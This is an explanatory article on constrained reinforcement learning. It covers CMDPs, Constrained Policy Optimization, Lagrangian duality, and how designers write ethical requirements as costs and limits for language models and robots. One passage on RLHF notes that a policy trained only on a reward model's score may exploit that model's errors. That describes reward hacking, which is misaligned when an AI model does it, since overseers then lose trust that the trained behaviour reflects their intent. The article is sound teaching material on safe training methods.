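# Training models under a limit on expected alignment cost: constrained Markov decision processes and Constrained Policy Optimization

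## What does it mean to train a model under a limit on expected cost?

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximize a reward while keeping a separate cost at or below a limit that the designer sets in advance. The reward usually measures how well the system does its job, and the cost measures harm or rule-breaking. Mathematicians developed the theory for controllers with several objectives, such as high throughput and short delays. Researchers later applied it to simulated robots and, from 2023, to language models, where the reward scores helpfulness and the cost scores harmful content. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm for this kind of training, changes the system in small steps, with a proven ceiling on how far any one step can overshoot the limit.

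The limit applies to the average cost, so a system can satisfy it and still do harm, as long as the harm is rare or mild enough to keep the average within the limit.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1* explains the usual terms for beginners. The agent observes the *state* of its environment, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number for how good the result was. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the set-up is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). The *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Here it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights.

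For an assistant that answers prompts, the state is the conversation so far, including the latest prompt, and the action is the answer. The policy is the language model, because it assigns a probability to every answer it might give. A *trajectory* is a run from the first prompt to the end of the conversation. The reward might be a rating of how useful each answer was.

The *return* is the total of the rewards over a trajectory. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, often reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, for example, a reward two steps ahead is multiplied by 0.81. OpenAI justifies discounting intuitively, because money now is better than money later, and mathematically, because an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite number. One policy can produce many different trajectories, because the policy and sometimes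 the environment involve chance. Training therefore maximises the *expected return* J(π), the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, each weighted by its probability.

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state onward when the policy chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy chooses the rest. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better a is than the policy's average in the same state. A positive advantage is a reason to make the action more likely.

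### Adding a cost and a limit

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more cost functions and a limit for each. A cost function, like a reward function, assigns a number to each step. For the assistant, let the cost be 1 for each harmful answer and 0 for any other answer. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) uses the same kind of cost for simulated robots, with a cost of 1 when a robot touches or enters something it should avoid.

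The *expected cost* J_C(π) is then the cost version of the expected return:

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and E stands for the average over trajectories. With d as the limit, the training problem is:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) states the problem in this form, but allows any number of costs, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*, and the feasible set contains all such policies. Solving the problem means finding the policy in that set with the highest J.

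*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formulation assumes at least one policy meets the limit. This is easy to arrange for an assistant, at least if refusals are assigned zero cost, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Such a model also earns almost no reward, so it is unlikely to be the best policy that meets the limit.

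The best feasible policy in a CMDP may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the assistant can answer a certain prompt in detail, which earns a reward of 1 but is harmful one time in five, or briefly, which earns 0.4 and is never harmful. If each harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.1, always answering in detail breaks the limit, with an expected cost of 0.2. Always answering briefly is feasible but earns only 0.4. Choosing between the two with a fair coin flip has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and an expected reward of 0.7. Eitan Altman, who set out the theory of CMDPs in 1999, proved that in problems with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every time step, but that rule may be random. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomness in connection with several constraints, though this example requires it with only one.

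### Working out an expected cost

Suppose every conversation has three prompts and the assistant's current policy produces four kinds of conversation.

| Answers, in order | Share of conversations | Cost with γ = 1 | Cost with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless, harmless, harmless | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| harmful, harmless, harmless | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| harmless, harmless, harmful | 4% | 1 | 0.81 |
| harmful, harmful, harmful | 2% | 3 | 2.71 |

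Without discounting, J_C = 0.04 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.14, or fourteen harmful answers per hundred conversations. With γ = 0.9, J_C = 0.04 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 2.71 ≈ 0.127. So at a limit of d = 0.13, the same policy with the same answers is feasible with discounting and infeasible without it. A harmful third answer seems no less bad than a harmful first one, so the undiscounted total seems more natural for this assistant. Ray and colleagues used undiscounted totals in their robot experiments, but the theory behind CPO assumes that γ is strictly below 1.

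The expected cost of 0.14 is an average over the conversations in the table, most of which have a cost of 0 and a few of which have a cost of 3. Nobody knows the exact share of conversations at each cost, so training has to estimate J_C from a sample. With these numbers, a sample of 100 undiscounted conversations would give an estimate of 0.14, give or take about 0.05, which is too rough to tell whether the policy is over a limit of 0.13. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the margin to about 0.005.

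Values and advantages can be defined for costs as well as rewards. Suppose the last prompt of a conversation asks about a drug dose, and the current policy gives a harmful answer 5% of the time. If a harmful answer has a cost of 1 and a harmless answer has a cost of 0, the expected cost from that state is 0.05. The harmful answer's *cost advantage* is therefore 0.95, and the harmless answer's is −0.05. Their average, weighted by the current policy's probabilities, is zero, as it is for any policy. A new policy that answered harmfully 10% of the time would have an expected cost advantage of 0.10 × 0.95 − 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.05, which equals the increase in expected cost in that state. CPO uses estimates like this to predict how a policy change will affect expected cost before running the new policy.

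### Language models as policies

Researchers describe a language model as a policy in two ways, and *CPGD* (2025) defines both. In the first, each action is one token (a word or a piece of one), the state is all the text so far, and the next state is that text plus the new token. In the second, the whole response is a single action, so there is no next state when the model answers a single prompt.

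The conversation in the table treats whole responses as actions. If each conversation had only one prompt, J_C would be the chance of a harmful answer, averaged over prompts, and discounting would have no effect. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead treats each token as an action and models text generation as a CMDP in which each kind of cost has a budget. The two views differ less in practice than they appear to, because the reward usually depends only on the finished text. For instance, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models token generation as an undiscounted process in which only the token that ends the response has a non-zero reward.

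That reward often comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network (the reward model) learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only to maximize the score may exploit the reward model's errors, so RLHF typically also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

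The penalty is a multiple of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new policy π′ and an old policy π in state s, the KL divergence is the sum over all actions a of π′(a|s) × log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)). It is zero when the policies agree. If the drug-dose prompt has just two possible answers, raising the chance of the harmful one from 5% to 10% gives a KL divergence of about 0.021.

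CPO instead uses KL divergence to limit how far the policy moves in each update. It averages the divergence over states and caps it at a step size δ. The policy can still end up far from where it started after many updates.

### Three promises

Saying that a model "respects the cost limit" could mean that the final policy meets the limit, that every policy during training meets it, or that every action is harmless.

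The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy. It requires J_C ≤ d once training is over, so earlier policies may exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues credit previous methods, which adjusted the penalty weight on cost during training, with converging to policies that meet this requirement.

When a system learns by acting in the real world, its behavior during training matters a great deal. Achiam and colleagues give the example of a factory robot arm that could hurt people working nearby while it learns to assemble a new product. A training run can have high costs early on and still end well under the limit, so Ray and colleagues record both the cost of the final policy and the average cost per step over the whole of training. They also say that dangerous trial and error is usually not a concern when all the training happens in a simulator. Much the same is presumably true of a language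 model if no user reads the answers it produces in training, but not of one that operates live systems while it learns.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" aims for a guarantee that covers every policy during training. Its abstract claims "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". The "near" is important because the paper proves that one update can exceed the limit by at most an amount that shrinks with the step size. Elsewhere the paper claims to guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout training, without the "near", but the theorem for the practical algorithm supports only the weaker wording.

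A limit on expected cost still allows individual harmful actions. The policy in the table would be feasible at a limit of 0.2, and could have been feasible throughout training, yet one conversation in ten contains a harmful answer. To rule out such answers, a designer has to limit the cost of each step the policy might take. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) calls this a state-wise constraint, and its standard example is a self-driving car, which has to avoid collisions at every moment. The average in a CMDP is also taken over starting points, so a policy can be unsafe from a particular state and still meet the limit, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) stresses. For example, the assistant could always give harmful answers on one topic if few users ask about it.

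A designer can, in principle, use a limit on expected cost to constrain every individual action. *FISAR* (2020) describes how to rewrite a constraint on individual actions as a constraint on a total, with a 0-or-1 cost, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. If the limit d is then set to zero, the expected cost can meet it only when the probability of a violation is zero. But a limit of zero leaves no room for sampling error or for an update that overshoots slightly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaces its initial requirement that every response be harmless with a limit on expected cost, on the grounds that reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible response.

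Whether a limit applies to the average or to each action is also independent of when it must hold. Zhao and colleagues divide state-wise methods into those that keep every action safe during training and those that do so only once the policy has converged.

### From Altman to language models

In Altman's theory, linear programming finds an exact optimal policy if the states and actions are few and the designer knows the transition probabilities. This method doesn't work for a walking robot or a language model, which has too many states to list. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm that could train neural networks under cost limits with a guarantee about each update. They tested it on simulated robots, with policies of a few thousand parameters. Ray and colleagues later proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research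 on safe exploration, meaning trial and error that does no unacceptable damage. In 2023 Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter language model Alpaca-7B under a limit on expected cost, in what they believed to be the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. Instead of CPO's update, they used a penalty on each unit of cost, called a multiplier, and adjusted it during training.

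## Why set a limit instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward?

A designer who wants fewer harmful answers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Training on r − λc, where λ is a number the designer picks, needs no new algorithm because the problem is still an ordinary MDP. Limiting the expected cost is harder. Under mild conditions, every limit has a matching penalty at which the best policy under the limit also earns the highest penalised reward. But other policies may earn the same penalised reward, and the designer rarely knows the matching penalty beforehand.

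### Turning the limit into a price

The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ ≥ 0 is the *multiplier*. A policy loses λ for each unit of expected cost above d and gains λ for each unit below it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the penalty for violating the limit. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as maximising the expected total of r − λc. A fixed penalty is therefore a multiplier the designer chose in advance.

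Suppose an assistant has two possible answers to a single prompt. The risky answer has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe answer has reward 0.4 and cost 0. If the policy gives the risky answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.4 + 0.6p and its expected cost is p. With a limit of d = 0.1 on expected cost, the best policy gives the risky answer 10% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.46.

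With a penalty of λ, the risky answer is worth 1 − λ and the safe one is worth 0.4. The best policy always gives the risky answer if λ is below 0.6 and never gives it if λ is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the two answers are worth the same, so every value of p is equally good, including the one that is best under the limit. At a penalty of 0.59 the policy incurs ten times the permitted cost, and at 0.61 it earns 0.06 less reward than the limit would have allowed.

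The figure of 0.6 is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit increases. For any limit d between 0 and 1, the best feasible policy gets a reward of 0.4 + 0.6d, so raising the limit by 0.01 raises the best reward by 0.006.

We can find this λ without first solving the constrained problem. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. g(λ) is never lower than the best feasible reward, because the second term of L never lowers the value of a feasible policy. In the example, g is 1 at λ = 0, 0.73 at λ = 0.3, 0.46 at λ = 0.6 and 0.5 at λ = 1. The lowest value, 0.46, equals the best feasible reward. Finding the λ that minimises g is the *dual problem*, and the *duality gap* is the difference between the minimum of g and the best feasible reward. *Strong duality* means the gap is zero.

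### Occupancy measures and the linear program

In the two-answer example, expected reward and expected cost are both straight lines in p. They are usually curved when a policy takes more than one step. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows why with a process that has two states, left and right. At each step on the left, the agent stays with probability p and otherwise moves to the right, where it remains. If it starts on the left and γ = 0.9, it spends 10% of its discounted time on the left when p = 0 and 100% when p = 1. At p = 0.5 the share is 18%, whereas a straight line would give 55%.

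The remedy is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. This is its *occupancy measure*:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of x add up to 1. The expected return is the sum of x(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form with c in place of r, so both are linear in x. The average of two policies' occupancy measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy. In the two-state process, the policy with p ≈ 0.91 spends 55% of its discounted time on the left.

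A CMDP with finitely many states and actions thus becomes a *linear program*, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to:

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a
- Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every s

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in s′. The last constraint makes the time spent in each state match the rate of arrivals. Dividing each x(s, a) by the sum of x(s, a) over all actions in s turns the solution into a policy. Kushwaha and colleagues leave out the division by 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.9 would allow ten times the intended cost.

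The program also shows why the best policy may have to be random. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) note in *Embedding Safety into RL* that the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and a linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner. A cost limit cuts off part of the solid, and the best remaining point may lie on the cut, between two of the original corners. In the two-answer example, the original corners are "always risky" and "always safe", and the cut falls a tenth of the way along the line between them.

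Randomized policies can be hard to defend because they raise questions of accountability, as in Szepesvári's example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees. But deterministic policies can earn less reward. In the two-answer example, the best one under the limit earns 0.4 instead of 0.46. Szepesvári also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

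A limit also changes which planning methods work. Dynamic programming, the classic method for ordinary MDPs, finds the best action in each state from the best actions in the states that follow. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) point out in *ACPO* that this fails for CMDPs, which is why the theory uses occupancy measures instead. It fails because all states share one limit, so how much risk the policy should take on one prompt depends on the cost it incurs on the others.

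### When the duality gap is zero

A linear program has no duality gap if it has a solution, so a finite CMDP has no gap if some policy meets every limit. Robots have continuous states and actions, which require a separate proof. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives one, assuming that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, which is known as *Slater's condition*.

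The proof uses the curve of best achievable reward against the limit. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two limits gives a policy that meets the average of the limits and earns the average of the rewards. The curve therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. At any given limit, some straight line touches the curve from above, and its slope is the matching penalty weight.

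Slater's condition also bounds the optimal multiplier λ. In the two-answer example, the always-safe policy has an expected cost of 0, which is 0.1 below the limit, so its Lagrangian is 0.4 + 0.1λ. At the optimal λ, no policy's Lagrangian exceeds 0.46, so 0.4 + 0.1λ ≤ 0.46 and λ is at most 0.6.

The theorem covers the set of all policies, meaning every possible choice of action probabilities in every state. A neural network of fixed size can only represent some of these. Paternain and colleagues therefore prove a second result for networks that can come within ε of any policy, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, in the worst state. The answer to the dual problem then falls short of the best feasible reward by at most

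(B₀ + ‖λ‖₁ B) × ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ bounds the reward per step, B bounds each cost per step, and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tightened version of the problem. If both bounds are 1, the multipliers add up to 0.6, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, then the shortfall is at most 1.6, while the total reward can reach 100.

It is less clear how small ε is in practice. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in the literature do not qualify, because the network outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A language model avoids this restriction because it assigns a separate probability to every token, but its ε still may not be small.

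They also tested the theory on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges. The shorter route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when an exact planner found the best policy for each penalty weight. It shrank more slowly with a single approximate policy update per weight. The gap was larger when the agent had to treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

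The duality gap can reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for one transition probability. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### The right price may not identify the right policy

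Paternain and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the constrained and penalised problems are equivalent. Two years later, the same four researchers qualified this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that strong duality gives the best achievable reward, but a designer needs a policy that achieves it. The policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the right penalty weight always include the best constrained policy, but they may also include policies that break the limit.

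One example is an agent that patrols two sites from a base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. The agent can do this by flipping a fair coin to choose between its two allowed moves. Suppose the designer instead replaces the requirements with a bonus for time at each site, where time at the base is worth 1. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the sites. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays at that site forever. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward.

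Such ties must be common, because an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP once the penalty weight is fixed. So whenever only a random policy is optimal under the limit, it must tie on penalized reward with a deterministic policy that doesn't solve the constrained problem. Szepesvári makes the same argument and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the evenly random one gives the opponent nothing to exploit.

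Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy the multiplier as an input and adjusting the multiplier while the agent runs. The agent then switches between extreme policies so that its long-run average meets the requirements. The two-answer assistant would alternate between stretches of safe answers and stretches of risky ones. The usual alternatives to CPO adjust the multiplier only during training.

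### What a KL penalty changes

RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty as well, which removes the ties. Suppose the assistant maximises the expected value of r − λc minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The best policy then multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the reference policy gives the risky answer with probability q, the new probability p satisfies

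p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((0.6 − λ)/β)

The table shows how often the assistant gives the risky answer when q is 50%.

| Penalty λ | No KL penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | almost 100% | 73% |
| 0.60 | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0% | almost 0% | 27% |
| 0.82 | 0% | almost 0% | 10% |
| 1.00 | 0% | almost 0% | 2% |

Each penalty now has exactly one best policy, and at β = 0.1 a penalty of 0.82 gives the 10% share of risky answers that the limit allows. But the right penalty depends on β and on the reference policy. It is about 0.62 at β = 0.01, and about 0.53 if β stays at 0.1 but the reference policy gives the risky answer only 5% of the time. A designer who changes either one has to find the penalty again, but can leave the limit at 0.1. When β is small, the behavior is also still close to all-or-nothing. At β = 0.01, raising the penalty from 0.61 to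 0.65 cuts the share of risky answers from 27% to under 1%.

CPO caps the KL divergence of each update without changing the objective. Milosevic and colleagues consider this an advantage of such methods, because adding an explicit penalty to the objective can change which policy is optimal.

### Fixed penalties on a simulated robot

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with fixed penalties in a task called Ant-Circle. A simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle, and leaving it incurs a cost. They tested fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 using trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which caps the KL divergence of each update, as CPO does, but has no cost limit. The paper prints the penalised reward with a plus sign in front of the cost, but the results make sense only if the cost was subtracted.

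With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very high costs. A penalty of 5 kept its costs low, but the robot never learned to earn any reward. CPO, which computes a new multiplier at every update, reached the intended trade-off without any tuning of the penalty.

The jump between 1 and 5 resembles the jump at 0.6 in the two-answer example, but the cause may be different. The always-safe assistant follows the best policy for its penalty. The robot may instead have failed to explore. If it is penalized every time it stumbles out of the safe region early in training, it may stop trying to run before it learns how much reward running can bring. Achiam and colleagues report no results for penalties between 1 and 5, so the experiment doesn't show that every fixed penalty fails, but it does show that a designer could easily miss the right one.

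### The case for a fixed price

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is true of exactly those preferences that satisfy five axioms. One of them, *independence*, requires that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that they would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.

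A designer with a strict limit violates this axiom. At d = 0.1, the designer prefers "always safe" to "always risky", because the second breaks the limit. But the preference reverses when the designer mixes each policy with the safe answer nine-tenths of the time, since the designer prefers a policy that is risky a tenth of the time to one that is never risky. A critic could fairly call this incoherent, because each risky answer brings the same reward and does the same harm whether or not the limit has been reached.

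One reply is that the axioms are too strong. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a single reward can express only goals that can be compared on one scale, and recommends openness to other ways of describing goals. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a reward that depends only on the state and action cannot express a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. But a limit still puts harm on the same scale as reward. By choosing d = 0.1, the designer implicitly values a risky answer's harm at 0.6 of reward, and someone who thinks the harm is worse than that should set the limit at zero. At a limit of zero, any penalty above 0.6 gives the same policy as the limit.

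The all-or-nothing behavior also matters less when prompts vary. Suppose every risky answer has a cost of 1, but its extra reward over the safe answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. With a penalty of 0.9 per unit of cost, the best policy gives the risky answer only when the extra reward is above 0.9. This happens on a tenth of prompts, so the expected cost is 0.1. A penalty of 0.8 would give an expected cost of 0.2. In this example, a fixed penalty can match any limit, and the policy gives risky answers only where they add the most reward.

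A penalty is easier to justify than a limit when the designer knows what a mistake costs. If a wrong delivery costs a company £20 to put right, the designer can subtract £20 instead of choosing a tolerable number of wrong deliveries. A fixed penalty also treats similar cases alike. Suppose only one prompt in five offers the two-answer choice and the rest carry no risk. A limit of 0.1 then lets the assistant give the risky answer to half of the prompts that offer the choice, up from a tenth when every prompt did. The harm per answer is the same in both situations, and a penalty of 0.7 would rule out the risky answer in both.

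For language models, though, the right penalty is usually harder to know than the right limit, because a reward model's scores have no natural unit. If a new reward model multiplied every score by ten, the critical penalty in the two-answer example would rise from 0.6 to 6, and an old penalty of 0.7 would be too small to deter anything. A limit of at most one harmful answer in a thousand would not need to change, although someone would still have to decide what counts as harmful and why one in a thousand is acceptable. Paternain and colleagues say that specifying a limit is often considerably simpler than choosing a weight, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

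## How can ethical requirements be written as costs and limits?

A designer turns an ethical requirement into a cost and a limit by defining what counts as a violation, scoring each violation, deciding how the scores add up over time and choosing the limit d. Most of the moral judgement goes into these choices, because the training algorithm uses the resulting numbers as fixed inputs.

### From a norm to a number

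The master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. The robot must not push anyone off the bridge, and it must rescue anyone who has fallen into the river. To write the prohibition as a cost, the designer needs an event that a sensor or simulator can detect, such as a collision that knocks a person into the water. The duty to rescue is harder to write as a cost because violating it means failing to act. The designer could set a cost of 1 for every drowning, but the robot would then incur it even when it could not have arrived in time.

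The scores also determine how violations trade off against each other. Suppose an assistant incurs a cost of 10 for revealing a stranger's address and 1 for insulting the user. A limit of 0.1 on the average cost per conversation allows it to reveal an address in 1% of conversations or insult the user in 10%. A designer who finds that trade-off unacceptable should give each violation its own limit.

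Designers can also infer scores from people's behavior. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) starts with a reward that ignores the rules and searches for the penalties that make a set of demonstrated routes most probable. This suits rules that people sometimes have good reason to break, such as a speed limit in an emergency, because the size of each penalty reflects how much the demonstrators gave up to obey the rule. But the penalties will also reproduce the demonstrators' bad habits. For language models, the score usually comes from a network trained on human or machine judgements.

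The next choice is whether to count repeated violations. In the earlier example of three-prompt conversations, every harmful answer counted, so the undiscounted expected cost was 0.14. If only the first harmful answer in each conversation counts, the expected cost is 0.10, which is the probability that a conversation contains a harmful answer. This number is easier to explain to the public, but the assistant has no reason to avoid harmful answers after the first. The state must also record whether a violation has already happened, because the cost of the next answer depends on it.

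### The limit as a tolerated rate

A limit *binds* when the best policy's expected cost is exactly d. This happens whenever a policy that breaks the limit would earn more reward than any policy that meets it. If a feasible policy's expected cost were below d, mixing in a little of the more rewarding policy would raise the reward and still meet the limit. This is why the best assistant in the two-answer example gives the risky answer exactly 10% of the time. If violations bring in reward, d is therefore likely to be roughly the rate of violations the designer gets, rather than a worst case that training rarely approaches.

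Discounting makes that rate harder to read from the limit. If each violation costs 1 and has the same probability p at every step, the expected discounted total over an endless run is p/(1 − γ). A limit of 0.1 therefore allows an average of one violation per thousand steps at γ = 0.99, but only one per ten thousand at γ = 0.999.

It also helps to convert the rate into a number of incidents, because a low rate can still allow many of them. At one harmful answer per thousand conversations, an assistant that holds a million conversations a day would give a thousand harmful answers a day.

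The choice of d needs a justification. Makarova and Abbas (2025) admit in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a probability threshold can look arbitrary, but they point out that engineers often derive one from the failure rates of a system's components and from an assurance case, which is a documented argument that the system is acceptable for its intended use. This makes sense for a robot's brakes. Bad medical advice has no component failure rate, but a designer could start from how often competent doctors make the same mistake. The multiplier also helps, because it shows how much reward is gained by loosening the limit slightly. If allowing two harmful answers in a thousand instead of one barely improves the assistant, the looser limit is hard to justify.

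In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) leave open who should choose a system's ethical requirements, but they want affected users, consumer groups and policymakers to join the discussion, partly because ethical principles differ between cultures and change over time. In their example of a film recommender for children, parents identify some suitable and unsuitable films, and the system's designer sets a parameter that determines how far those choices override the ratings. With a cost limit, one person can likewise define a violation while another decides how often it may happen. The second person has a conflict of interest if they work for a company that profits from the reward while other people suffer the harm. That seems a good reason to at least publish the limit d, and preferably to let someone outside the company approve it.

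In *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, Keerthana and Gupta (2025) propose a CMDP for apps that recommend support to people with conditions such as depression or addiction. The reward covers engagement and how well a recommendation fits the user's emotional state, and the cost covers emotional and ethical violations. They call the cost limit d an "ethical or emotional risk threshold" and say that it could represent the tolerance for emotionally inappropriate recommendations, user distress or clinically unsafe actions. Those harms differ so much in severity that a single budget looks unwise. The reward also includes a penalty for safety violations, so the same harm can count twice.

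Keerthana and Gupta describe a simulated environment, several baselines and a set of measures, but report no results, even though their conclusion mentions experiments. They therefore did not show that the proposal works. They also give no value for d and no procedure for finding one. They say that a CMDP guarantees that unsafe actions stay below the threshold, but elsewhere acknowledge that a formal guarantee would strengthen the work.

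### Ethics as an objective or as a constraint

Researchers who want reinforcement learning agents to behave ethically have more often added ethics to the reward than imposed it as a constraint. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) is a systematic review of papers published before January 2024. It gives the number of papers reviewed as 62 in one passage and 48 in another. It lists 13 papers under multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an ethical score is an additional reward alongside the task reward, and only three under constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

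Whether ethics is treated as an objective or a constraint affects what happens below the limit. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are harmful and the limit is 10%. If ethics is an objective, the assistant still gains by cutting the rate to 4%. If it is a constraint, the assistant gains nothing from that cut, and training will push the rate up to 10% if harmful answers earn more reward. But an objective doesn't limit harmful answers, so a large enough task reward can outweigh any number of them.

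An objective can also give credit for good deeds. A constraint could do this only with negative costs, which are dangerous because they can offset violations. If a rescue cost −1 and pushing someone into the river cost 1, the delivery robot could rescue two people, push one in and still have a total cost of −1. Costs for ethical violations should therefore usually be zero or more.

Vishwanath and colleagues think researchers should now treat both framings as established and focus on how to represent ethics within them. They also found that most of the algorithms came with no explicit statement of who decides what is right and wrong, and that research teams rarely shared test settings. Researchers therefore mostly compared their ethical agents with agents that had no ethics at all.

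### MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark of 98 environments based on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Each environment is a small grid in which an agent can move, pull levers and push people, animals or robots. The agent earns 100 for reaching its goal, loses 100 if it gets hurt, and loses a little with each step. The software reports moral violations separately as a cost, and they do not affect this reward.

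A norm in MoralityGym names a pattern of behavior, gives it a rank, and either prescribes or prohibits it. Let ρ be the degree to which a policy shows the pattern, from 0 to 1. The policy's score on the norm, M, is ρ if the norm prescribes the pattern and 1 − ρ if it prohibits it. A *morality chain* is a list of norms in order of priority, and the *morality metric* combines their scores:

morality metric = Σ wᵢMᵢ / Σ wᵢ

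The lowest norm has a weight of 1. Each higher norm's weight is the sum of all the weights below it plus 1, with the total divided by β, the smallest score difference the designer considers significant. With two norms and β = 0.01, the higher norm's weight is (1 + 1)/0.01 = 200. These weights ensure that a significant improvement on one norm always outweighs all the norms below it combined.

The cost uses the same weights. If a norm concerns an event, such as pushing someone, the agent's first violation in an episode adds the norm's full weight to the cost, and repeats add nothing. If a norm concerns an amount of harm, the added cost is the weight multiplied by the harm as a fraction of the maximum.

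In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. The agent can pull a lever, which diverts the trolley towards three people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. The table applies the formulas to each choice.

| Choice | Deaths | Cost, "never push" ranked first | Metric, "never push" ranked first | Metric, "fewest deaths" ranked first |
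|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.6 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 200.2 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Each ranking produces the choice it should. But when "never push" comes first, the two lives saved by the lever raise the metric by only 0.002.

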